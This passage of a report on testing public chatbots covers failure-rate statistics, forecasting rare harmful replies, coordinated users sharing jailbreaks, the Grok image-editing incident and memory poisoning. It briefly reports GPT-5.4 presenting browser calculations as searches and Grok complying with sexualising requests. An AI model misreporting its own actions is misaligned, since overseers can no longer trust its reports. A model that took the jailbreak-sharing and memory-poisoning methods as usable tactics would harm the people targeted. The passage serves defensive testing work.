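The percentages are the chances of finding at least one failure. In the first column, for example, the probability that nine tests of order requests all miss is (80/90)⁹, or about 34.6%. Proportional division does at least as well as random choice in both columns. Equal division, which is what "we tested every category" often amounts to, does much worse when the failures are in the big category.

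A real chatbot doesn't meet the conditions, because its categories of abuse overlap, nobody knows their sizes, and red-teamers don't choose requests at random. So a developer has to weigh the categories by judgement, giving more hours to severe harms and new features. The developer can also categorise attacks by method. *SoK* (2026), a study of prompt injection, sorts attacks into six classes by how they are built, and proposes measuring a test by the classes it covers instead of the number of prompts. The study presents this as an implication for test design and has not shown that it finds failures faster.

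The planners are right, then, that the shop should keep its list of harms and use it to divide the testers' time. But the list's usefulness for planning doesn't support the premise that a chatbot that passes one case will pass the rest, so the shop still cannot cite the list as proof that it is prepared.

### Fault and bad luck

After an attack, anyone can always name the cell that would have caught it. Hamlet and Taylor compare this to shooting an arrow first and then painting the target where it lands, a scheme they credit to the cartoonist Walt Kelly. An outsider who has just read about the slur in the nickname will feel that any competent tester would have tried it, but before release the testers saw thousands of possible tests that looked about equally promising.

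It is fairer to ask whether the testers, given what was known at the time, had good reason to try this path before the ones they did try. They had a strong reason if something similar had already happened to another product, or if the possible harm was grave. The time needed for testing matters too. Suppose the shop's bot has 20 features and settings that might interact, which form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The shop's four testers have 320 hours. At ten minutes a test, they would need about 127 hours to try every pair for each of four harms, and 760 hours to try every group of three. The shop had time to test all the pairs, so it has little excuse for missing a serious one. If the attack needed three features together and nothing like it had happened before, missing it may just have been bad luck.

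By this standard the slur in the nickname is the shop's fault, though not a scandalous one. Failing to anticipate the former husband is worse, because companies that hold addresses have long had to deal with callers who pretend to be the customer, and the harm could be terrible. The teachers' case is mixed. Asking a homework bot for the answer takes a minute, and the rule against direct answers shows that many of them had foreseen the request. But they were beginners, and Xiao and colleagues put much of the blame on training that urges people to test broadly without teaching them how to attack their own bots.

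Recording deliberate exclusions in the scope makes these judgements easier, and Chang and colleagues ask benchmark makers to keep the same kind of record. If the shop wrote before release that it was skipping groups of three features for lack of time, anyone who reads the scope later can see that it considered those groups but didn't test them.

Bad luck is also a weaker excuse than it seems. Once an attack is public, every developer with a similar feature has a reason to test for it. A shop that knows it has left hundreds of combinations untested can expect that one of them may work, even if it can't predict which. Even if the shop couldn't be blamed for missing that particular attack, it may still be at fault if nobody was watching the comments page when it happened.

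## What a clean test shows about use at scale

Suppose the shop's testers send its bot 3,000 messages meant to draw out a slur, and the bot never produces one. The shop then opens the bot to the public, where it receives a million messages of the same sort. Despite the clean test, the bot could still produce about a thousand slurs.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the bot fails on one attempt. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, the chance that all n attempts pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would have given a clean test less than a 5% chance. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three.

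With 3,000 clean attempts, the limit is 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 in a million. The true number of slurs could be zero or as high as that limit, and the test can't distinguish between the two. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the shop would need three million clean attempts. At ten minutes each, that is 500,000 hours of work, and its four testers have 320 hours in total. If all 1,920 of the conversations they have time for are clean, the limit is about 1,560 failures in a million. For each combination of topic, language and entry point, they can spare only nine conversations, which would give a limit of 28% if all nine are clean.

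Only attempts on the final version count. If the bot fails on attempt 1,500 and the shop repairs it, another 1,500 clean attempts would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 2 in 1,000. That limit doubles if the reviewers recognise only half of the failures they read.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, compares the company's safety tests with real ChatGPT conversations for four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. On a test built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, all four scored 0% for extremist content. In real use, an automated grader found such content in 0.1 to 4.6 of every 100,000 replies, depending on the model. A test of a few thousand prompts would usually miss even the highest of these rates, GPT-5.4's.

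Even much larger samples can miss rare failures. The team searched about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. It assumed that there could be up to ten new kinds and that its audit would notice one only if that kind occurred at least ten times. Under those assumptions, the search could rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about 29 replies per million. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

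### The chance that one message works

Replies to the same message vary, so a tester who sends each message once and records a pass or a fail misses useful information. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a message's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The simplest way to estimate this probability is to send the message many times and count how often the behaviour appears.

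Many requests that a model seems to handle safely still have a small chance of drawing a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but 74% of them at least once when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

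An automated judge decided which replies were harmful, so some of the replies it flagged may have been harmless. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the requests at least once, even if the model never gave a harmful reply. This judge probably made fewer such errors, since it flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo.

Suppose a chatbot receives n messages with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Jones and colleagues describe the risk in three ways:

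- **Worst-query risk** is the largest of the n probabilities. It describes the best message an abuser has.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of messages whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. It describes how common reliable attacks are.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the chatbot answers each message once. All n replies pass with probability (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ), so the aggregate risk is 1 minus that product.

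The measures can disagree sharply. In a hypothetical case, two bots each receive 10,000 messages. Every message to the first bot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a slur. For the second, one message produces a slur 63% of the time and the other 9,999 never do.

| Measure | First bot | Second bot |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.01% | 63% |
| Behaviour frequency (above 50%) | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
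| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |

Both shops are equally likely to see a slur on the first day. The first has no single message to block, but an abuser who copies a successful message from someone else will almost certainly get a refusal. If the second shop can find the one message that works, it can remove the risk by blocking it, but until then anyone who learns that message can use it at will.

### Forecasting from the worst messages in a test

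A small test seldom contains the most dangerous message that a large public will send. Jones and colleagues try to predict how dangerous that message will be from the most dangerous ones in the test. Their procedure, the Gumbel-tail method, has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of messages from the same source as the messages in real use, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities, which would otherwise crowd together near zero.
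3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the sample scored at least as high as each. In a sample of 1,000, the top score has a share of 1 in 1,000 and the tenth has a share of 1 in 100.
4. Plot the logarithm of the share against the score, and fit a straight line through the ten points.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of messages expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast of the worst-query risk.

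The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the data. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, shows that the largest values from many distributions tend toward one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the line becomes straight far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues support the choice of Gumbel with an analogy to how language models' errors shrink with more training. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method depends mainly on how well it predicts.

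If the line is straight, the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold. Suppose the shop tests 1,000 messages, and the best one works 1 time in 100 and the tenth best 1 time in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm then goes from −3 to −2 over the first tenfold step, so each further step multiplies the logarithm by two-thirds. This example draws the line through two points instead of ten to keep the arithmetic simple.

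| Number of messages | Logarithm of the worst probability | Worst probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | −2 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.33 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.89 | 12.9% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −0.59 | 25.6% | Forecast |

No message the shop tested worked more than once in a hundred tries, but the shop should expect the public to send one that works about once in four tries.

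### How well the forecasts did

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model without the usual refusal training write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They split the questions into small test sets and large sets that stood in for public use, then compared forecasts from the small sets with results from the large ones. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the predictions of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% were.

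The Gumbel-tail method fits a line to the ten highest scores, while the simpler log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to all of them. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate because it encourages a developer to release.

A factor of ten is a generous margin, because a shop that plans for a message to work 1 time in 1,000 may find that it works 1 time in 100. Some forecasts were much further off, and the average error across all settings corresponds to a factor of about 50, against 250 for the baseline. Forecasts this accurate are good enough for a developer to tell whether a risk is negligible or urgent, but too rough to support a promised failure rate.

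Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues also sampled whole replies and looked for useful content. The forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5, though for at most 10,000 questions. When no test question produced such content more than half the time but a question in the larger set did, the forecasts predicted this in 75% of cases.

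The main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, which all date from 2024 and are now old. No one checked the forecasts against millions of messages, because producing that many is too expensive.

Later research seems to have improved the measurements that go into such forecasts more than it has tested the forecasts themselves. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates of single rare events, which the method can use as input. Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate elicitation probabilities with a tenth to a twentieth of the usual samples, though it requires access to the model's internals. They then used 30% of a collection of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%, with good results. The results are encouraging, but this task is much easier than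 forecasting risk at scale, because the predicted set was little more than twice the size of the one used to predict it and probably contained rewordings of the same requests.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026) used a different method to test two recent commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generate random prompts, keep those with the worst results, and search among similar prompts for worse ones. If they keep the worst tenth three times in a row, the remaining prompts represent about one in a thousand. The method needs as few as 200 prompts. For these two models, however, the team measured only excessively long replies. The prompts are also strings of word fragments that no customer would type, and the team warns against reading the results as rates in real use.

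### Attack types nobody has seen yet

All these calculations concern a failure that the developer has already defined. A developer also wants to know what share of successful attacks will be of a type that no tester has found. The Good–Turing method estimates this share by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

Suppose the shop's testers record 400 successful attacks and sort them by type, and 40 of the attacks are the only one of their type. The estimated chance that the next success will be of a new type is 40/400, or about 10%. This is because any of the 400 could have come last, and in 40 of those cases the last success would have been of a type not found among the other 399. There is no reason to expect the 401st success to be very different. If the shop perfectly repaired every type it had seen, about a tenth of the attacks that would have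 succeeded before the repairs would still get through.

The estimate is rough for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that holds for any mix of types. With 400 observations, the true value is within about 26 percentage points of the estimate, with 95% confidence, so the shop can be 95% confident only that the chance is below about 36%. The error is typically much smaller, but guaranteeing that it is within five points would take more than 10,000 successful attacks.

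The result also depends on how the testing team defines a type of failure. Almost every failure is new if each wording counts as its own type, but almost none is if all "hate speech" counts as one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a practical definition, under which a failure is new if the repairs made so far would not have prevented it.

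Software testers already use the estimate. *STADS* (2018) describes a test in which a program fed millions of randomly altered files to an image-reading library and recorded the path each file took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million files, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the next file had about a 7 in a million chance of revealing a new path. After 24 hours, the chance was below 1 in a million. A tester might have continued because the latest new path had turned up only 31 seconds earlier, but the estimate implied that the next one would take about 15 minutes.

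A developer who keeps checking such an estimate and stops when it looks low enough will tend to stop when chance has made it too low. Li and colleagues offer a limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. For each possible rate of new failures, they imagine a gambler who bets that the true rate is lower. The gambler wins a little on every attempt that reveals nothing new and usually loses much more when a new failure appears. If the true rate were that high, the gambler could not expect to profit, so a large profit is evidence that it is lower. In trials on records of real sessions with AI coding assistants, the method gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing estimate corrected for repeated checking.

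### When the public differs from the testers

The rule of three, the Gumbel-tail method and the Good–Turing estimate all assume that messages in use come from the same distribution as messages in the test. This assumption can easily fail for a kitchen shop's chatbot. Suppose the shop's 3,000 clean attempts all resemble what ordinary customers write, but 1% of public messages come from pranksters whose methods nobody tried. The test doesn't measure how the chatbot handles those messages, all of which could cause failures, so the upper limit on the overall failure rate is about 11,000 in a million instead of 1,000.

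Even small differences in wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings.

The shop can still calculate a limit if it knows how much the distributions could differ. If it is confident that no sort of message is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use can be at most five times the rate in the test, so 3,000 clean attempts leave a limit of 5,000 in a million. If the shop can't justify any such factor, the clean result applies only to messages like those it tried. Any failures found in testing still count, whatever messages the public sends.

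A developer can reduce the mismatch by testing with real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour later changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts chosen to be difficult. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

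The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21. The error seems to have come mainly from differences between the test environment and the live product. The team estimates that testing in an exact copy of the live environment would have kept the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. A shop that tests its chatbot without the real refund tool might make a similar mistake.

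A new bot has no earlier conversations to draw on. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Public chats are therefore a usable substitute for general conversation, but they probably include few attempts to cheat a kitchen shop.

### Repeated attempts and attackers who learn

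The rule of three also requires independent attempts. If the shop's 3,000 attempts consist of 30 wordings sent 100 times each, the shop learns a lot about those wordings but little about others. If each wording either always works or never does, the shop effectively has 30 attempts, and its limit is nearly 10% instead of 0.1%. It is safer to count wordings, or even the separate ideas behind them, and accept the higher limit.

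Good–Turing estimates are biased in a different way, because a red-teamer who finds a successful attack usually tries variations of it. That type of attack soon appears several times and no longer counts as seen once, so the estimate falls even though nobody has explored anything new. *STADS* found that its estimates became more accurate as testing went on, despite a similar bias in its automated tool, but that tool ran for days and produced millions of inputs. A shop with a few hundred attacks can instead calculate the estimate from a separate sample in which testers choose each attack without regard to earlier results.

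Failures cluster when users' messages depend on one another. If a thousand people send the same message because one of them posted it, the chatbot will tend to fail for all of them or none. The average number of failures stays the same if the overall mix of messages does, but the shop may see none for weeks and then hundreds in an hour. In practice, people copy the messages that make the chatbot fail, which changes the mix and raises the average.

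The assumption that attackers don't adapt is the least realistic for a public chatbot. Jones and colleagues made it in their misuse experiments but acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their messages to the model. Someone who wants a slur will modify messages that nearly worked rather than draw new ones at random, so the worst-query risk matters more to him than the average failure rate. He can also resend a promising message. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a message that works 1 time in 1,000 has a 95% chance of working at least once in 3,000 tries.

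A forecast from random messages is best read as a minimum for such a person, since he could send random messages too and will usually do better. The developer can also search for failures directly, by having testers or software improve each attack in turn. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare to matter, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. It also doesn't provide a failure rate, because the searchers select messages that succeed.

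A clean adversarial test still supports a claim about effort. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets the risk remaining after an automated test as the risk from an attacker with similar or fewer resources and no more efficient tools. By analogy, if four testers spend a total of 320 hours attacking the shop's bot and fail, one prankster working over a weekend will probably fail too, but a forum of a thousand people can put in the same number of hours in about twenty minutes.

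## When users count as coordinated, and why it matters

A thousand people on a forum can help one another, and some kinds of help cause failures that the shop's four testers can't find by sending one message at a time. The shop therefore can't prepare for the forum just by paying for more hours of that testing.

Users are coordinated when their attempts help one another. They may share an aim, pass on messages or methods that worked, divide the work, or have a joint effect on the system. They don't need a leader or a plan. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of research on social media, treats planning as a matter of degree. Some campaigns have a central organiser, while some viral trends arise because many people copy what they see others do. The survey also separates authenticity from harmfulness, so real people using their own names can coordinate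 to do harm, and a network of fake accounts can be harmless.

### Five cases

A developer can sort the people who abuse its chatbot by what they share.

| Case | Aim | Finds | Work | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One persistent user | His own | Kept to himself | All his own | That of one account |
| Many independent users | Separate, though often alike | Not shared | Not divided | Adds up by accident |
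| Imitative crowd | Often alike, never agreed | Shared, usually in public | Not divided | Joint but unplanned |
| Organised group | Agreed | Shared, often in private | Divided among members | Joint and often planned |
| One operator with many accounts | One person's | Available to every account | Divided among accounts | Joint and planned |

A persistent user is, for example, a prankster who spends a weekend trying to make the shop's chatbot insult a religion. He learns from his failures, but nobody else benefits unless he posts what he learned.

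Independent users are probably very common. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey in which 28% of participants had deliberately jailbroken a chatbot. Many people do it to explore the chatbot's limits, amuse themselves or get information it refuses to give. If 99 such people fail to jailbreak the shop's bot, the hundredth learns nothing from their attempts. The rule of three fits this case best because it assumes independent attempts.

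In an imitative crowd, people copy a request after seeing it work for someone else. Their motives can differ, from wanting a laugh to wanting to hurt someone. The users who passed around Tay's repeat function largely behaved this way.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a more organised community, a 4chan board where some users request fake nude images of real people and others make them. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 such images and videos, mostly with automated classifiers. A small core of active producers sustained the board and taught newcomers how to make their own, and one of these producers made 780 items. Users relied mainly on open models, which people can run without a chatbot developer watching, but the board still shows that strangers can divide work without pay or a formal organisation.

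Many communities fall between a crowd and an organised group. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites an earlier study that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) describes a spectrum from scripted manipulation to behaviour that aligns spontaneously. A single forum may move along this spectrum within a day.

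If one person opens a hundred accounts and uses them together, the accounts are coordinated even though no one else is involved. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) classes someone with a single fake account as inauthentic but uncoordinated. The shop sees only accounts and often can't tell who is behind them, so it should count someone running many accounts together with the crowd and the organised group.

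### An argument for a separate threat model

The case for giving coordinated users their own threat model has three premises:

1. Attackers need different threat models when their abilities differ in ways that change what testers should do.
2. A group can reuse finds, alter shared state, divide tasks and amplify results, which one person can't do with the same number of prompts.
3. Tests that vary only the prompt can't reveal failures that depend on these abilities.

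*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* describes threat modelling as a structured way to identify, analyse and prioritise risks, so a threat model should account for what users are able to do. A difference in ability calls for a separate threat model only if it changes the test. A prankster who types quickly can do more than one who types slowly, for example, but testers don't need a threat model for each.

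Some chatbots can be harmed by a group in ways that one user couldn't manage alone, while for others one user is enough. This depends on how the chatbot handles shared state, which is anything one user can change that affects what other users get. Suppose a shop's bot adjusts its replies according to customers' ratings and counts one rating per account. If 500 people each praise a rude reply once, the bot counts 500 ratings, but if one person praises it 500 times, the bot counts only one. But if the bot has a shared memory that accepts notes from anyone, one person can corrupt it alone.

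Dividing a task helps coordinated users when a filter checks each conversation separately, because each person can ask for a part that looks harmless. It doesn't help if the filter would have allowed the whole request. Amplification requires an audience. A customer may ignore one insulting reply from the bot under her post, but a hundred may drive her off the page. For a private chatbot without shared state, reusing finds may be the only one of the four abilities that matters much.

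The premise about tests applies to much current practice. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that most of the practitioners in its study judged risk from single-turn interactions (one message and one reply). If the chatbot starts afresh for each message, a test can't show whether one user's ratings have changed the replies another user gets. Testers can still find the message that a crowd would copy, so the premise applies to how a group uses that message, but not to discovering it.

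Some testing methods come closer to group behaviour. *Reality Check* suggests exercises in which testers coordinate or learn from each other's discoveries. If the shop gave one tester's successful message to the others, it could measure how often the message worked for them.

### Is a group only more prompts?

In the search for a failure, a thousand users who make fifty attempts each have the same odds as one person who makes 50,000, if each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose each attempt on the shop's bot has a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing a slur. The expected number of slurs in 50,000 attempts is 50,000/20,000 = 2.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99995⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. The shop's testers would probably miss the problem, since 3,000 attempts at this failure rate produce no slur 86% of the time.

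Now suppose the person who gets the first slur posts the message that produced it, the other 999 users all try it, and it works for 60% of them. About 600 people get a slur, with only 999 extra messages sent, 2% more than before. At the original odds, those extra messages would have produced 0.05 failures on average. Volume explains why somebody finds a working message, but hundreds of people use it because that person shared it.

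This affects what the shop should spend money on. If it halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, the chance that somebody on the forum finds a working message falls only from 92% to 71%. The average number of users who get a slur, including cases where nobody finds a working message, falls from about 550 to about 430. If the shop instead halves the share of people for whom a posted message works, perhaps by blocking it quickly, the average falls from about 550 to about 280.

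The 60% is an assumption and may be much too high. *PrompTrend* (2025), which collected jailbreaks from online communities and tried them on several models, reports success rates of 2.8% for those from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. At 2.8%, the posted message would work for about 28 of the other 999 members, still roughly ten times as many chatbot failures as without sharing. These averages may include many posts that never worked, whereas the message in the example had just succeeded when it was shared. Members can also resend the message. If each try had an independent 2.8% chance, about 76% of them would succeed within fifty tries, but resending wouldn't help if the message either always or never worked for a given person.

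Working in groups doesn't seem to make users' attacks much more ingenious. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real users' jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. Simple attempts can still succeed, so this finding is little guide to how often jailbreaks work, but it does suggest that a forum helps attackers mainly by letting them share attacks. The paper also warns that a really novel attack, perhaps from academic research, could spread rapidly.

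### One person with a script

Another objection is that one person could imitate the whole forum. With a script and a thousand accounts, he could send the successful message a thousand times and get the same 600 slurs. He could also cast 500 votes or divide a task among his accounts. These attacks depend on the number of accounts, not the number of people behind them, so the shop needs only one tester with many accounts to reproduce much of what a group would do.

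A group of real people still has some advantages over an operator with a thousand accounts, because each member has different grudges and knows different people, such as classmates and former partners. Cui and colleagues classified 55.8% of the material on the 4chan board as depicting people who weren't celebrities, and they link this to requests aimed at people in users' own social circles.

The shop can use the same simulated attack for both the operator and the crowd, but a safeguard that stops the operator may do nothing against the crowd. If the operator's accounts share a payment card or a network address, the shop may be able to close them all at once, but a crowd's accounts have no such link.

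### A convenient excuse

The phrase "coordinated attack" suggests a determined enemy whom no company could have resisted. Microsoft used it to describe what happened to Tay, although there is clearer public evidence that people shared what worked than that they followed a plan. Outsiders have little chance of checking such a claim. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* reports that researchers have been good at detecting coordination but have had limited success in telling harmful coordination from harmless, or authentic from inauthentic.

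That is a good reason for distrust when a company blames an incident on coordination. The red-teaming plan should still cover groups, because a company that has written "users will copy one another's successes" in its threat model can hardly call copying unforeseeable later. A company that blames coordination should at least say how many accounts took part, what they shared and when.

### Grok's image editing

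A far larger incident than Tay's began in the last days of 2025. It involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X (formerly Twitter). Grok has a public account on X. Users can address it in replies to other people's posts, and it answers in public. In late December, X added an "edit image" button that let users alter pictures on the platform (Fatimah 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, Deutsche Welle). People asked Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly.

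The harm was already known. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, cites a 404 Media article from May 2025 about Grok removing women's clothes in public on X. Digital Camera World says Grok began refusing similar requests after an earlier report. If so, the refusals either didn't cover the new feature or had stopped working by December.

The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for such requests. It traced the first recent success to 17 December and found hundreds of requests by 30 December. Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025), a short post by a company that sells image-detection software, says the trend seems to have begun with adult-content creators who asked for sexualised pictures of themselves as marketing. Almost immediately, other users made similar requests about women who did not appear to have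 consented. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

Two teams separately estimated how many sexualized images Grok had produced. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023, used a random sample of Grok's images. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) made the other estimate for the New York Times in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

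| | CCDH | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| Total images | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images examined | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Sexualised images of women |
| Share | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimate | 3 million | 1.8 million |

According to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the 20,000 images in CCDH's sample (65%) were sexualised. Of these, 101 probably showed children, which CCDH scaled up to an estimate of about 23,000. The sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point either way. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

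The definition and the classifier are more serious sources of doubt. CCDH used an AI tool to sort the images, and it counted realistic pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH didn't look at the requests, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures Grok invented. The adult creators' pictures of themselves would count too. The three million is therefore an estimate of all sexualised images, and the number showing real people who had not consented must be lower.

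The New York Times team used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It measured the share of such images over seven days in January, applied that share to all nine days, and called its estimate conservative. Neither estimate covers what people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

A third count roughly agrees. Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January for *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, so about 43% of all the images showed women dressed this way. The dates and definitions differ from the New York Times's, but it seems unlikely that either team was far off.

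X restricted image generation on the platform to paying users on 8 January, according to the New York Times, or 9 January, according to Engadget. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing. By then regulators in several countries had opened investigations. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The app and the website could still produce sexual images, and Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

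### Was it coordinated?

Most of the evidence suggests a crowd of users imitating one another. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's collection came from 8,500 users, or about 2.4 images each, though the collection was incomplete and the true average may be higher. *Grok'd*, a report by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), examined 1,625 abusive requests from a single hour on 7 January and found that more than half used similar or repeated wording. The twenty most active accounts included users in at least ten countries, and only six had joined in 2025, so they don't look like accounts that one operator had just created.

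The analysts took the repeated wording in requests about men as a sign of "dogpiling and coordinated harassment". Users could produce the same pattern by copying, without any agreement between them. The analysts also collected the requests by keyword, which would make the wording look more uniform than it was.

Some users were more organised. According to The Quint, people on Reddit shared requests that had worked and discussed how to change them when Grok began to refuse. Indicator cites 404 Media's report that users on Telegram were exchanging tips. But AI Forensics stresses that users of Grok's account on X "did not need to circumvent the system", because plain requests worked. The Telegram users may account for some of the most extreme images, but the millions of images of people in bikinis can be explained without them.

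The share of the growth that came from imitation is harder to determine. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times as many. The new button, Musk's post, press coverage and copying all came within about two weeks, so the daily totals don't show how much each contributed. The hundreds of requests The Quint found by 30 December show that the trend had started before Musk joined in.

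These users count as coordinated under the definition used here, because one person's public success helped the next. Most of them probably hadn't agreed on a plan, so they wouldn't count under a definition that required one.

### What a test of single prompts would have shown

A tester with a photograph of a consenting adult and one plainly worded request could probably have found the failure in minutes. None of these sources gives the share of requests that Grok obeyed, but even if it was only half, five independent attempts would have had a 97% chance of producing at least one such image.

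Nana Nwachukwu, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told The Quint that a developer might overlook a request for a bikini because it resembles a harmless request for a green shirt. Grok also obeyed openly sexual requests, which are much harder to overlook. She argued that xAI should have caught the problem by red-teaming instead of testing Grok on the public. The sources don't describe what testing xAI did before it released the button, so xAI may have missed the failure, or found it and released the button anyway.

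The Grok case is therefore a poor example of an attack that only a group could find. A single test would have produced an unacceptable image, which should have been enough to delay the feature. A group threat model would have helped more with judging how bad the failure could get. One test wouldn't have shown that onlookers can learn what to type from every success, because a public reply displays the request next to its result.

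It also would not have shown what happens when several people pick the same victim. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests to Grok. Under one such post, a series of users asked for degrading or sexual versions, and Grok complied each time. A daily limit of ten images per account would have stopped few of these requests if most people made only two or three. A limit on editing other people's photographs, or on the number of edits under one post, would have been more useful. Testers need several accounts to check the per-post limit.

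## Users who change what the chatbot says to others

The people who copied one another's requests to Grok learned what to type, but their requests didn't change Grok itself. When a chatbot has shared state, one user's actions also change the replies other users get.

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into three operations. The system writes a record after serving one user, reads some of its records when serving another, and generates a reply from the new request and those records. Suppose a café owner tells a kitchen shop's bot that by "a large kettle" she means the ten-litre urn, and the bot saves this in a memory shared across all customers. When a student later asks what a large kettle costs, the bot reads the note and gives him the price of the urn. Neither customer has done anything wrong. If the shop kept a separate memory for each customer, the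 note could affect only the café owner.

### Five forms of shared state

| Form | When it affects others | Whom it can reach | How the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | With the next trained version | Everyone who uses that version | Return to an earlier version, or train again without the text |
| Training on ratings | With the next trained version | Everyone who uses that version | Return to an earlier version, or train again without the ratings |
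| Common memory | As soon as the system saves a note | Users whose requests bring up the note | Delete the note and whatever the bot saved because of it |
| Retrieval of public posts | As soon as the bot's search can find the post | Users whose questions bring up the post | Block the post or its source |
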